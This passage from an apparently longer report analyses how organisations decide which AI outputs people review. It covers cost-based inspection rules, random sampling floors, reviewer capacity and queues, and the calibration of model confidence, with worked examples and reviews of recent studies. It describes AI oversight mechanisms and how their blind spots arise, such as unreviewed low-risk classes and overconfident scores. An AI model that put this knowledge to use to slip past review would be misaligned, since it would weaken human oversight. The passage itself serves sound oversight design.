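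W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised Japanese manufacturers from 1950, turned this into a rule for inspecting parts in *Out of the Crisis* (1986). SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a consultancy's newsletter, sets out the terms. Let *k*₁ be the cost of inspecting one part, *k*₂ the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective part, and *p* the average fraction of parts that are defective. If a factory inspects a share *s* of the parts at random, the average cost per part is

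*s* *k*₁ + (1 − *s*) *p* *k*₂,

plus the cost of replacing defective parts, which is the same for every *s*. The expression is a straight line in *s*, so its lowest point is at one end. The factory should inspect every part if *p* is above *k*₁/*k*₂ and none if *p* is below it.

One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost 30 cents and repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so the break-even fraction was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were defective, so testing wasted nearly 30 cents a circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60 of them. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents or pay $500 to correct a mistake later, so the break-even fraction was 0.05%. Since 0.1% of transactions contained a mistake, the store should have checked them all.

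Deming's rule and the expected-loss rule both compare *pk*₂ with *k*₁. Deming applied his to parts that nobody could tell apart before inspection, so the whole stream gets a single answer. The claims company can tell its four classes apart, so it can apply the rule to each one. It then reviews none of A and B and all of C and D, for £1,220 a day. That is £2,780 less than £4,000, and the saving comes from being able to distinguish the classes. A company that doesn't know which outputs are risky doesn't have that advantage, but it still shouldn't settle on 15% as a way of catching errors.

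The manufacturing evidence for the rule is modest. In 1985 Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems, analysed several examples in which factories followed the rule by inspecting everything and saved money or avoided costs. The examples were selected cases rather than results from a trial. Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting, but in several of the examples full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

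### Sampling to find out whether the error rate is stable

Deming's rule assumes a known and steady fraction of defects. Those who favour sampling can reply that an organisation learns whether its error rate is steady by taking samples. SPC for Excel accepts this, advising that "no inspection" should still include enough checks to know that the supplier's process is in statistical control, meaning that its results vary only by chance.

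Deming (1971) describes such a process in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*. Twenty workers did the same job, and a chart showed that their defect rates varied around an average of 2% by no more than chance would explain. Blaming the workers with higher rates would have been a mistake, because the causes, perhaps the materials, lighting or machines, were common to all of them and only management could remove them. Similarly, if a week's sample of claims letters shows the same steady error rate in every office, the company should examine the system and its instructions before the staff who submit the requests.

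The claims company can draw the same sort of chart from its random sample. At an error rate of 6.9%, a sample of 150 contains about ten errors on average, and the usual limits, three standard deviations either side of the average, run from two to 19 errors. A rise from eight errors one day to 12 the next is no reason to act, but a day with 20 suggests that something has changed, perhaps the model or the kind of request customers are sending. If the error rate doubled, the chart would more likely than not show it on the first day.

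A company can also check a sample from each batch and review the rest only if the sample has too many errors, as Dodge and Romig did with telephone parts. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* applies this method to office records as well as manufactured goods. In one plan, an inspector checks 50 items from a batch of 2,000, and the batch fails if more than two have errors. Whatever the original error rate, the average rate after inspection is at most about 2.7%, because few bad items get through when errors are rare, and when they are common, most batches fail and the inspector corrects them.

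The statistician Alexander Mood proved in 1943 that if a process is stable, the number of defects in a random sample is independent of the number in the unchecked remainder. Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory*, explains the result in answer to an article that had misread it. Each item from a stable process is like a separate toss of the same biased coin. Suppose the claims company's error rate is a steady 6.9%, and it finds five errors in Monday's 150 checks and 18 in Tuesday's. It should still expect about 59 errors in the other 850 outputs each day, so Tuesday's higher count is no reason to check the rest of Tuesday's outputs but not Monday's. Barnett points out that the sample does give some information about the day's total, because the total includes the errors in the sample.

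Checking the rest of a batch after a bad sample therefore helps only when the error rate varies from batch to batch. Such variation seems more likely for a language model answering the public than for a machine stamping parts, since suppliers update models and customers change what they ask. But a company should look for this variation in its own records before paying for the extra checks.

Sampling offers even less protection when errors are very rare. Baudin considers a supplier that has delivered three defective parts in a million and sends 1,000 a day. The chance that a day's delivery contains no defects is 99.6%. Inspecting a random 260 of the parts and finding them all good raises that chance only to 99.7%, because the other 740 are as likely to contain a defect as before.

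Manufacturers' reasons for sampling apply only partly to AI outputs. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a chapter in the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how sampling was used for bullets in the Second World War, when testing every bullet would have left none to fire. Reviewing an AI output doesn't destroy it, so the remaining reasons to sample are the expense and delay of checking everything. NIST also quotes Harold Dodge, one of the inventors of sampling inspection, who by 1942 was recommending more inspection for the characteristics that mattered most and less where quality was already good. He wanted the amount of checking to depend on both how serious an error would be and how likely it was.

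### Errors that the score misses

The main objection to risk-based review is that it misses errors in outputs that are wrongly scored as low-risk. Suppose that each day the system files ten disputed large payments as routine replies. Each has a 10% chance of being wrong and an error cost of £1,000, so their combined expected loss is £1,000 a day. The expected-loss rule assigns each payment an expected loss of 20 pence and lets all ten through without review. Since nobody reviews class A, the company's records show no errors there, and a manager could easily take this as proof that the class is safe. If the company then retrains its score on the reviewed outputs, the training data will contain no examples of this mistake. A random 15% share would include, on average, one or two of the misfiled payments a day.

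A company can answer this objection and keep the expected-loss rule by adding a random floor, which gives every output a minimum chance of review, as Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm does. In the claims example, the rule leaves 850 outputs a day unreviewed. If the company reviews 50 of them at random, each of the 850 has a 1 in 17 chance of review.

To estimate the total number of errors, the company has to weight what it finds. Let π be the probability that a given output receives a review. An error counts as 1/π errors, a method called *inverse-probability weighting*. A wrong output enters the count with probability π and adds 1/π when it does, so on average it adds exactly one. The estimated total is

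Σ 1/π, summed over the errors that reviewers find.

The average is correct regardless of each output's score, as long as π is above zero for every output. Exempting class A from the floor because it is considered safe would lose this property for the class that most needs checking.

Each sampled output had a 1 in 17 chance of being selected, so it represents 17 outputs. If reviewers find four errors among the 50 sampled, the estimate is 68 errors among the 850. The true expected number is 62, with 12 in class A and 50 in class B. Outputs in classes C and D are certain to be reviewed (π = 1), so the roughly seven errors found there count once each. The estimate for the whole day is therefore 75 errors in 1,000 outputs, or 7.5%. Without the weights, the company would divide 11 errors by 200 reviews and get 5.5%, which is the error rate only for the mixture of outputs it chose to review.

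Four errors give only a rough estimate of the error rate, with a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 160 errors among the 850 outputs. After 20 days, the company would have made 1,000 of these checks and, at the expected rate, found about 73 errors. The interval would then narrow to roughly 48 to 76 errors a day. Even the first day's result can be enough for some decisions. At £10 each, 160 errors would cost £1,600, less than the £3,400 needed to review all 850 outputs. The score's estimate of how often the £10 errors occur would therefore have to be very wrong before the company should review both classes in full.

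The floor adds only £164 a day to the company's total, which rises from £1,220 to £1,384, because its fifty checks cost £200 and avoid about £36 of losses. However, it finds rare, expensive errors slowly. On average, the checks reach one of the ten misfiled payments every 1.7 days, but a wrong one only every 17 days. Reviewers will therefore discover the misfiling much sooner if they check whether each output belongs in its class as well as whether the answer is right.

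### Drawing items in proportion to their value

Counting errors is a poor way to measure losses when a few errors cost a hundred times as much as the rest. A simple random sample of 50 from all 1,000 outputs would find an expensive error about once every three days. Financial auditors face the same problem when a ledger contains thousands of small invoices and a few very large ones, and many use *monetary-unit sampling*. The auditor treats each pound in the ledger as a separate item, draws pounds at random or at regular intervals, and checks the invoice that contains each pound drawn. An invoice for £1,000 is then 100 times as likely to be checked as one for £10.

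The claims company could do this with error costs, which would total £158,500 if every output in the example were wrong. To choose 50 outputs to check, the company goes down the list keeping a running total of error costs. It starts at a random point and picks the output at every £3,170 of the running total. About 47 of the 50 checks fall on large payments, and reviewers find more than two expensive errors a day on average. The company still needs inverse-probability weighting to estimate the total loss, so it divides the cost of each error found by that output's chance of being picked. That chance is about 32% for an output whose error would cost £1,000 and about 0.3% for one whose error would cost £10, so each error found represents £3,170 of loss, whichever class it comes from.

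Because the method selects invoices by recorded value, it works well for finding those that overstate what a customer owes. But an invoice recorded at £10 that should read £1,000 is only as likely to be selected as any other £10 invoice, and one missing from the ledger can't be selected. The ten large payments filed as routine replies would be missed in the same way, so a company that selects outputs by recorded value also needs to check some chosen regardless of that value.

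## Reviewing as many outputs as the staff can handle

The fifty checks a day in the last example may be all the staff have time for. An organisation usually hires reviewers well before it knows what they will have to read, so the number of reviews on a given day depends on who is at work. The capacity rule takes that number as given.

### What one more review costs a fixed team

The case for the capacity rule starts with the example's £4 charge per review. A company that pays an outside firm per review saves £4 whenever it skips one, but a company with salaried reviewers saves nothing, because it pays the same wages whether they read 50 letters or 150. When a company with salaried reviewers escalates one more output, the reviewers either skip another one or take longer to reach everything further back in the queue.

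Most research on deferral treats the cost of asking a person as a constant, and Wang and Rachev (2026) object to this in *Operating Imperfect AI*. They think a constant makes sense for crowdsourced work, where a firm can buy as many answers as it likes. In a fraud unit or a hospital department, each extra case delays the ones after it, so its cost depends on how busy the team is.

A rule that ignores capacity can also ask for more reviews than anyone can do. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) treats the review team as a queue. If λ outputs arrive in a day and a share *r* of them goes to review, then *k* reviewers who can each finish μ reviews a day keep up only if

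λ*r* < *k*μ.

To review 15% of 1,000 outputs at 30 reviews per person, the company needs more than five reviewers. Five could handle the average workload, but the backlog would still tend to grow, because reviewers can't use a quiet morning to read letters that arrive in the afternoon. The system in that paper produces a set of plausible answers for each case and sends the case to a person unless the set contains exactly one answer. When the staff can't keep up, the system allows a higher error rate, which shrinks the sets and sends fewer cases to review.

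### Fifty reviews in four different orders

With only 50 reviews to spend, the company's total depends heavily on the ranking. The reviewers in this table are still perfect.

| Ranking | Outputs reviewed | Loss avoided | Total for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 50 from class D | £5,000 | £2,820 |
| Error cost alone | About 33 from C and 17 from D | £2,333 | £5,487 |
| Random | A mixture of all four | £381 | £7,439 |
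| Error probability alone | 50 from class B | £100 | £7,720 |

The totals for the best and worst rankings differ by £4,900, although the same people work the same hours. Every total includes £200 for those hours, so the differences don't depend on whether £4 is the right price for a review. Ranking by error cost alone avoids almost half as much loss as the best ranking and needs no probabilities, so it is a reasonable stopgap for a company that distrusts its system's confidence scores.

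The best available score may also depend on how many reviews the staff can do. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, compared several scores on 1,208 days of records from the Columbia River. A classifier used weather and river flow to predict whether the water would be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. Missing a warm day cost as much as 100 reviews, and a false alarm cost as much as three. Each method ranked the days by the estimated saving from a review. The lowest cost came from a model trained on the raw weather and river data when people reviewed 5–10% of the days, from Chow's confidence rule at 15–20%, and from another selective-prediction method at 30–50%. Which method did best at each level matters little, because this is one task with illustrative costs and simulated reviewers. But a company choosing between scores should compare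 them at the number of reviews its staff can do.

### The shadow price of capacity

If there is time for at most *k* reviews, Yu and colleagues prove that the cheapest policy is to review the *k* outputs with the largest expected savings, stopping early if the next review would save nothing. A review's saving is the loss it avoids minus its cost. Because the company reviews the outputs with the largest expected savings first, each review is expected to save no more than the one before it.

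| Reviews a day | Class of the next output | Loss avoided by the next review | Saving after the £4 cost | Total at the end of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | D | £100 | £96 | £2,820 |
| 50 to 150 | C | £20 | £16 | £1,220 |
| 150 to 400 | B | £2 | −£2 | £1,720 |
| 400 to 1,000 | A | £0.20 | −£3.80 | £4,000 |

When capacity is full, the amount that one more review would save is called the *shadow price of capacity*. It is £16 between 50 and 150 reviews, so within this range, lending a reviewer to another department for the time it takes to do 20 reviews costs the company £320. Above 150 reviews it is zero, because the company has no use for more capacity.

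If a team has time for 300 reviews and always does all of them, the total comes to £1,520, £300 more than if it stopped at the expected-loss cut-off. The last 150 reviews go to class B, where the team spends £4 on each review to avoid an expected loss of £2. Yu and colleagues similarly distinguish a limit on reviews from a forced quota. A limit lets staff stop when no useful reviews remain, so it can never do worse than a quota of the same size.

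That £300 is right, however, only if the reviewers could be doing something else worth £4 a review. If they would otherwise sit idle, the company pays £1,200 for their day anyway, and having them read 150 letters from class B avoids £300 of losses at no extra cost, so they should spend the whole day reviewing. The right review cost is the value of whatever else the reviewer could be doing, which may be well below the wage on a quiet day and well above it during a rush.

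### Fixing the price or fixing the number

The expected-loss rule and the capacity rule can put outputs in the same order for review, because the theorem of Franc and colleagues gives the same ranking whether the price, the average loss or the share is fixed.

The order stays the same whichever limit the company has chosen, because swapping outputs can lower the expected loss of any selection that departs from the ranking, without adding reviews. For example, if the company reviews a class B output and releases a class C output, reviewing the class C output instead lowers its expected loss by £18.

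On an ordinary day, the company can reach the same 150 reviews in three ways. It can charge £4 for each review, require an average loss of no more than 73 pence per released output, or release 85% of its outputs. The target for the average is easy to misread as a limit on each output, though. If the company relaxed the target to £1, it could release 12 of the class C outputs, each with an expected loss of £20, because the routine replies have low expected losses and pull the average down. The cut-off for a single output would then be 20 times the target.

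The three settings part ways when the day changes. Suppose the volume doubles to 2,000 outputs and the mix stays the same.

| Outputs | Policy | Reviews | Average loss per released output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | £4 price, or a quota of 150 | 150 | £0.73 | £1,220 |
| 2,000 | £4 price | 300 | £0.73 | £2,440 |
| 2,000 | Quota of 150 | 150 | £2.29 | £4,840 |

A fixed number of reviews keeps the workload steady but exposes the customers and the company to more risk on busy days, whereas a fixed price keeps the accepted risk steady and lets the workload vary. The extra £2,400 in the last row comes from 150 class C outputs that nobody reviews, at £16 each. On a day with half the usual volume, the quota also costs more, but only £150 more, because the staff spend half their time on class B.

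The £2,440 is available only if the company can get another 150 reviews done. It would be worth paying up to £20 for each, in overtime or to an outside firm, because a class C review avoids £20 of expected loss. The same figure is useful in deciding how many reviewers to hire. If nobody can do the extra reviews at any price, the expected-loss rule with a £4 price produces a list that the staff can't finish, so somebody has to decide which outputs to drop. Dropping the lowest-ranked ones gives the same result as the capacity rule.

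The company can also make the two rules agree by raising the price of a review to include the review it displaces. On the busy day, reviewing one more class C output means leaving another unreviewed, so the full cost is £4 plus the £16 shadow price, or £20. At that price, the expected-loss rule escalates class D, and class C outputs break even, so the company fills its remaining 50 places from class C at random.

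### Fewer cases and more readers

A team can use its capacity to check fewer outputs more thoroughly. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) gave an early demonstration using photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors grade these photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, and the most important decision is whether the patient needs a specialist. The researchers used a grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussion as the correct answer.

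When Raghu and colleagues gave a neural network some images and divided the doctors' effort among the rest, the error rate was about 3.5%. Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the network about 4%, so a hospital that compared only these averages would have given every image to the network.

The researchers scored each image by estimating how likely a doctor was to be wrong and subtracting how likely the network was to be wrong. The images with the highest scores went to the network. If there was enough doctors' time for one reading per image and the network took half the images, each remaining image received two readings. The doctors were better than the network on only about 5% of images, so the second readings probably accounted for much of the benefit. The network's accuracy also varied widely between images. With the better of two ranking methods, the researchers could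 pick out a group containing 44% of the images on which the network made no errors.

Estimating both the doctors' and the network's errors gave better results than using the network's uncertainty alone, though even uncertainty alone beat both the doctors and the network working separately. Ranking by the true error probabilities did much better still. No hospital could do this, since it requires knowing the answers, but the gap suggests that better predictions of who will be wrong could help more than a slightly better network.

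The network is long out of date, and the 3.5% figure may make the result look slightly better than it was, because the researchers tried many ways of splitting the work on the same images. The study also counted every error equally. Still, it shows that comparing the average performance of people and machines can miss a better way to divide the work between them.

The claims company could apply this to its spare capacity. Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of the errors in what they read, and two reviewers' misses are independent. After one reading, a class D output still has an expected loss of £20, and a second reading would avoid £16 of it. A first reading of a class B output would avoid only £1.60, so a team that has finished classes C and D should read class D again before starting class B. In practice, two reviewers often miss the same errors, which would make the second reading less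 valuable.

### Letting outputs wait

Many outputs can wait for review, although so far any that the staff couldn't review the same day went out unchecked. Suppose the claims team can do 160 reviews a day, ten more than an ordinary day requires. On the day of doubled volume, it reviews all 100 class D outputs and 60 from class C, which leaves 140 class C outputs. The company can release these unreviewed, or hold them and review ten of them on each ordinary day that follows.

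An output that joins a queue of *n* others will wait about *n*/10 days. If each day of delay costs £1, the last of the 140 waits about 14 days at a cost of £14, which is less than the £16 that its review saves, so the company should hold all of them. If each day costs £3, the cost of waiting reaches £16 once about 53 outputs are in the queue, and the company should release the rest. At this daily cost, the cut-off starts at £4 when the queue is empty and rises by 30 pence with each output that joins it.

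Wang and Rachev derive a general rule of this kind. When an output arrives, the company should escalate it if

expected loss ≥ review cost + shadow price,

where the shadow price is now the increase in all future costs from having one more output in the queue. A longer queue raises the shadow price, so the company should become more selective as the backlog grows. When the AI system starts to perform worse, two effects pull in opposite directions. Each output is riskier, which favours review, but the company should also expect a rush of risky outputs and may want to save capacity for them. Wang and Rachev prove that the cut-off falls if the rise in immediate risk is the larger effect, and they think it usually will be where errors cost far more than delays.

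An organisation may decide that some outputs are too risky to release without review. If these arrive faster on average than the staff can read them, changing the cut-off can't help. Either the queue grows without end or the organisation breaks its own limit by releasing some of them unreviewed. It then needs more reviewers or fewer incoming cases.

The simulation is less convincing than the theory. It models a content-moderation team that receives ten posts a minute, with an AI system whose errors become twice as harmful during occasional bad spells.

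| Policy | Average total cost | Average queue | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Threshold adjusts to the queue | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Threshold adjusts to the queue and the bad spells | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

If the table is reliable, most of the benefit seems to come from watching the queue and very little from detecting the bad spells. But the paper gives the team's capacity as 7.5 posts a minute, while five reviewers who each handle 1.2 posts a minute can review only six. The fixed threshold is also a strangely weak baseline. It leaves an average of 0.22 posts waiting or under review, so the five reviewers are busy less than 5% of the time. Wang and Rachev attribute part of its poor performance to massive queues, which is hard to reconcile with that average.

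A better fixed threshold seems to exist. With the stated costs and a capacity of six posts a minute, the standard formula for a five-server queue gives a total cost of about 22 a minute for a fixed policy that escalates 46% of posts. If the published totals are also costs per minute, as the first row appears to be, this policy costs less than the one that is supposed to be optimal. The simulation therefore provides little evidence of how much an organisation would gain by adjusting its threshold to the queue.

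*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test, using language models' answers to mathematics problems and medical exam questions. One question arrives in each round, and the experts finish a review in about 35% of rounds. The paper counts a wrong answer as a loss of 1, a review as a loss of 0.25, and each round a question waits as a loss of 0.03. Without a queue, an answer would go to review if its probability of being right was below 1 − *c*/*L*, which is 75%. With the queue, the threshold is never above about 69%, because even a question that joins an empty queue may have to wait. The threshold falls further as the queue grows.

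The system starts without data on how often answers at each confidence level are right, and it gets that data only from expert reviews, which take up the same limited staff time. The algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose assumes the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the evidence so far, so it sends answers at levels with little data to the experts until it has enough. An algorithm that uses the simple average can overestimate a level's accuracy after a few lucky answers and stop sending those answers for review, which leaves it without the data to correct the estimate.

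The algorithms that allowed for the queue generally did far better than those that ignored it when reviews took time, and about as well when reviews were immediate. These results still come from simulations, which assume that experts are always right and that the penalty for waiting is known, but the comparison is fairer than the one in *Operating Imperfect AI* because the algorithms that ignored the queue were serious methods adapted from earlier work. For content moderation, *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) proposes a similar rule, which weighs the loss from relying on the AI system's judgement of a post against the congestion that one more review would cause.

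If the software doesn't adjust to the queue, the reviewers may do so themselves. *Queue & AI* (2026) models an office in which every AI draft goes to a person, who glances at it and then decides whether to check it properly. Each minute of checking delays the tasks behind it, so the reviewer checks only drafts that look risky enough, and fewer of them as the queue grows. The company's records would still list every draft as reviewed. This is a prediction from a model and not an observation of real offices, but it is plausible, and it means that a company which never sets a capacity rule may have one anyway. (Tired reviewers may also miss more of the errors in the drafts they do check.)

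### Dividing the work among several reviewers

A real team consists of people with different skills, and each of them has a limited day. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, study how to divide tasks among people and AI models when each must handle a set share. They prove that the best policy gives task *x* to the agent *a* with the highest value of

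μₐ(*x*) − λₐ,

where μₐ(*x*) is the agent's expected accuracy on that task and λₐ is the shadow price of that agent's time. People whom everyone wants to consult have a high price, so they receive only the tasks on which they are much better than the alternatives.

Suppose a senior reviewer is better than a junior one at everything. After review, a disputed payment has an expected loss of £5 if the senior checks it and £25 if the junior does. For a clear payment, the figures are £1 and £3. Using the senior instead of the junior reduces the expected loss by £20 on the disputed payment but only £2 on the clear one, so the senior should take the disputed payments and the junior the clear ones.

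Nobody knows the shadow prices in advance, so Wu and colleagues estimate them with a running counter for each agent. If a reviewer should handle 10% of the tasks, the counter rises by 0.9 when that reviewer receives a task and falls by 0.1 when someone else does, but it never drops below zero. The system subtracts a multiple of the counter from the reviewer's expected accuracy, which makes an overused reviewer less likely to get the next task. In tests with human annotators, classifiers and language models, this approach did better than dividing the tasks at random in the same proportions. The limits apply only on average over a long period, so a reviewer who receives 10% of the year's work can still get more than they can handle on a given day.

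*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) instead sets limits for each batch of cases, such as one day's work. Its method, DeCCaF, trains one model to estimate how likely the AI system is to be right on a case and another to estimate this for each reviewer. The second model needs only one reviewer's decision for each past case, which is about all that most companies record. A solver then searches for the assignment of the whole batch with the best expected result within everyone's limits. Proving that an assignment is the best possible may take very long, but running the solver for more than a minute on the researchers' machine brought no significant improvement.

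Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on applications for bank accounts, some of them fraudulent, with nine simulated analysts and one AI classifier. They varied the costs of the two kinds of mistake, the number of applications flagged for review and each analyst's capacity. On average, DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% compared with other methods. The gain is modest, and the simulated analysts' errors followed a formula that the researchers chose. The researchers also set in advance how many cases each analyst had to take, and gave the classifier only about a tenth of the cases. The tests therefore show how to divide a given number of reviews among people, but not how many reviews a company should make.

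Alves and colleagues cite staff absences as a reason to train the AI system separately from the rule that decides what to escalate. Some methods train both together and allow the system to do poorly on cases that people will handle, which improves the combined result of people and AI as long as those people are available. If half the reviewers are ill one day, the system has to decide many cases it never learned to handle.

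## Whether the model's uncertainty is accurate enough

In the claims example so far, the company has known the correct error probability for every class. A real company has to estimate these probabilities, and the expected-loss rule multiplies any mistake in the estimate by the error cost. An estimate that is one percentage point too low understates the expected loss by 10 pence if an error would cost £10, and by £10 if an error would cost £1,000.

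### What a wrong probability costs

Suppose the model estimates class C's error probability at 0.002 instead of 0.02. The apparent expected loss falls from £20 to £2, below the £4 cost of a review, so the company stops reviewing the class under the rule. Each day it saves £400 on reviews but loses £2,000 to errors, which raises its total daily cost from £1,220 to £2,820.

A wrong estimate does no harm until it crosses the cut-off, and the classes differ in how much room they leave.

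| Class | True error probability | Estimate that changes the decision | Gap in percentage points | Extra cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | Above 40% | 38 | £2,280 |
| B | 20% | Above 40% | 20 | £500 |
| C | 2% | Below 0.4% | 1.6 | £1,600 |
| D | 10% | Below 0.4% | 9.6 | £4,800 |

For the cheap classes, a rough guess is good enough. For class C, the estimate has to be right to within 1.6 points.

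The usual summary of calibration, *expected calibration error*, can hide a mistake of this size because it gives every output the same weight, whatever an error would cost. It groups outputs by stated confidence, measures the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If class C's estimate were the only wrong one, the expected calibration error would be 0.0018, or 0.18 percentage points. Most engineers would be very pleased with that figure, even though the company's daily cost has more than doubled.

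### Proving that an expensive error is rare

The company should release class C outputs unreviewed only if more than 99.6% of them are right, which takes 748 random checks without an error to confirm. In general, showing that the error probability is below *c*/*L* takes about 3*L*/*c* checks without an error. Each check costs *c*, so showing that a class is safe to leave unreviewed costs about 3*L*, or three times the cost of one error. That is £3,000 for class C. If an error would cost £10,000, it would take about 7,500 checks and cost £30,000.

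A firm that makes 20 such decisions a year would need 37 years to collect 748 checks, and it would replace the model many times before then. Even a confidence score of 99.9% doesn't remove the need for checks, because it is a claim about all the outputs that receive that score, and only checks on those outputs can support it.

For rare and expensive decisions, the company may therefore have to assume an error probability no lower than the upper bound its records support. Suppose 299 checks have found no errors, which supports an upper bound of 1%. At that probability, a £4 review is worthwhile whenever an error would cost more than £400. The expected-loss rule then depends only on the cost of an error, not on the confidence score. This is cautious, since the true error rate could be well below 1%.

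In the claims example, a rule based on stakes alone works well. If the company knew only that 6.9% of all outputs are wrong, it would put the expected loss at £69 for each large payment and 69 pence for each other output. It would review classes C and D and reach the same £1,220. The company needs separate probabilities when it has time for only 50 reviews, because the overall rate doesn't show that class D should come before class C. So when the stakes are high, a model's uncertainty is more useful for deciding which outputs to check first than for deciding which to leave unchecked.

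### Where the scores come from

A company can ask the model how confident it is, read the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer, or ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree.

The easiest way to get a model's uncertainty is to ask how confident it is. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard material, such as logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test, and underconfident on easy science and reading questions. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people. It can arise just because confidence responds only weakly to how hard a question is.

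The researchers asked models to guess the age at which a person would die and to give the chance that the guess was within one, five, ten or 20 years, so that only the difficulty varied. They took the true chance from official life tables. For the hardest version, within one year, the models' answers averaged 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. The average calibration error on this task was 3.7 points for five models sold as reasoning models and 15 points for six chat models. The lowest error for any model was 2.5 points, still above the class C limit of 1.6 points. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

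Stated confidence also tends to take only a few values. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recorded the confidence that 16 agent systems stated in 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4-mini used 36 different values and Gemini-3.1-Pro used five. Gemini models stated 100% on up to 73% of cases. Taken literally, 100% confidence makes the expected loss zero, so the rule would release those outputs however much harm an error would do.

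Token probabilities, which the model assigns to each word or part of a word, take finer values. They are most useful when the answer is a single label, because in longer text they partly reflect the choice of wording. Reasoning before answering can distort them. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, found that step-by-step reasoning made models more confident in their judgements of online content but worse calibrated. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that as Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, reasons for longer, its confidence can rise faster than its accuracy. These findings are compatible with those of Michael and colleagues, because that study compared different models, while these two varied how much the same model reasoned. A company that changes the amount of reasoning should therefore check its scores again.

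Confidence scores based on agreement between repeated answers may stay more accurate than token probabilities when the inputs change. When the language of the questions changed, the agreement-based method in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) had a calibration error of 0.08, against 0.14 for token probabilities. But a few samples can't identify very small risks. Ten matching answers get the highest score, and a model that would give a different answer one time in 50 still produces ten matches 82% of the time. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

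Uncertainty scores can produce stable review decisions without being accurate. *Stable Decision Routing in Agentic Financial AI via Self-Reported Uncertainty Signals* tested a model's stated uncertainty on 300 invented credit applications, altering their details to see whether the decision to involve a person changed. It changed 69% less often than under simple rules with similar review rates. This helps an office that wants consistent treatment, but the study does not show that the scores match the real chance of error.

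### The accuracy that models' decisions imply

An agent that decides whether to escalate may never state a probability, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found a way to infer one. Their cases came from records of human decisions, including 119,390 hotel bookings, 20,000 loan applications, film ratings, and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. A model first predicted what the person had done, such as cancelling the booking. In a second turn, it was shown its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

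In some runs, the prompt included a rule of thumb and its accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied the stated accuracy to find the thresholds mentioned earlier, at which each model escalated half the time. The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. According to the line fitted to their decisions, those two models would escalate more than half the time even when the prediction was certain to be right.

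The researchers then removed the accuracy figure. If a model escalated as often as it had when told that the accuracy was 90%, they took 90% as its estimate of its own accuracy. These estimates were too high in 201 of 304 (66%) combinations of model and type of case. The models' average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

Averages can make a model look much better calibrated than it is. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low for some loan applications and 27 points too high for some Wikipedia comments. These errors roughly cancel in the average. If a company used the estimates to choose what people review, reviewers would be sent sound loan decisions while bad moderation decisions went unreviewed.

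A model's estimate of its accuracy also didn't predict its escalation threshold. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest average estimate, 97%, but escalated most cases. A company therefore has to measure both, since correcting one doesn't change the other.

The prompts and fine-tuning that improved these models' escalation decisions mostly improved their arithmetic. Reasoning alone did not help Qwen3.5-9B, because it made better predictions but also escalated less. Fine-tuning taught it to follow the rule but not to estimate its own accuracy, so its decisions got worse when the prompt no longer stated that accuracy.

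### Choosing outputs with these scores

Better scores help only if they change which outputs people see, and some recent studies have tested whether they do. Bachar and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict when a language model's moderation decision would be wrong. Its inputs included token probabilities, stated confidence, and flags that the language model could raise when the evidence or the moderation policy was unclear. They compared it with rules that used only token probabilities, such as the gap in probability between the two most likely labels.

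The largest published gain was for GPT-4o-mini on English text. The test set had about 900 decisions, 150 of them wrong. Reviewing a decision cost about 64% as much as an error. The published cost was $38 with the learned predictor, $132 with the best simple score and $127 with no review. These figures can't be total costs, because at the stated ratio a review costs about 54 cents, so the predictor's 148 reviews alone would cost $80. The paper's formula leaves out the cost of an error once a reviewer catches it, then also subtracts the loss avoided, which counts the benefit twice.

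The published accuracy scores show how many errors each method caught, so the totals can be recalculated.

| Policy | Reviews | Errors caught out of 150 | Published cost | Recalculated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Gap between the two likeliest labels | 331 | 117 | $132 | $207 |
| Learned predictor | 148 | 105 | $38 | $118 |
| Perfect selection | 150 | 150 | Not given | $81 |

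The predictor is still clearly better than the simple score. Of the outputs it sent to reviewers, 71% were wrong, compared with 35% for the simple score. At these prices, reviews save money only if more than 64% of the reviewed outputs are wrong. But compared with no review, the predictor saves about 7%, not 70%.

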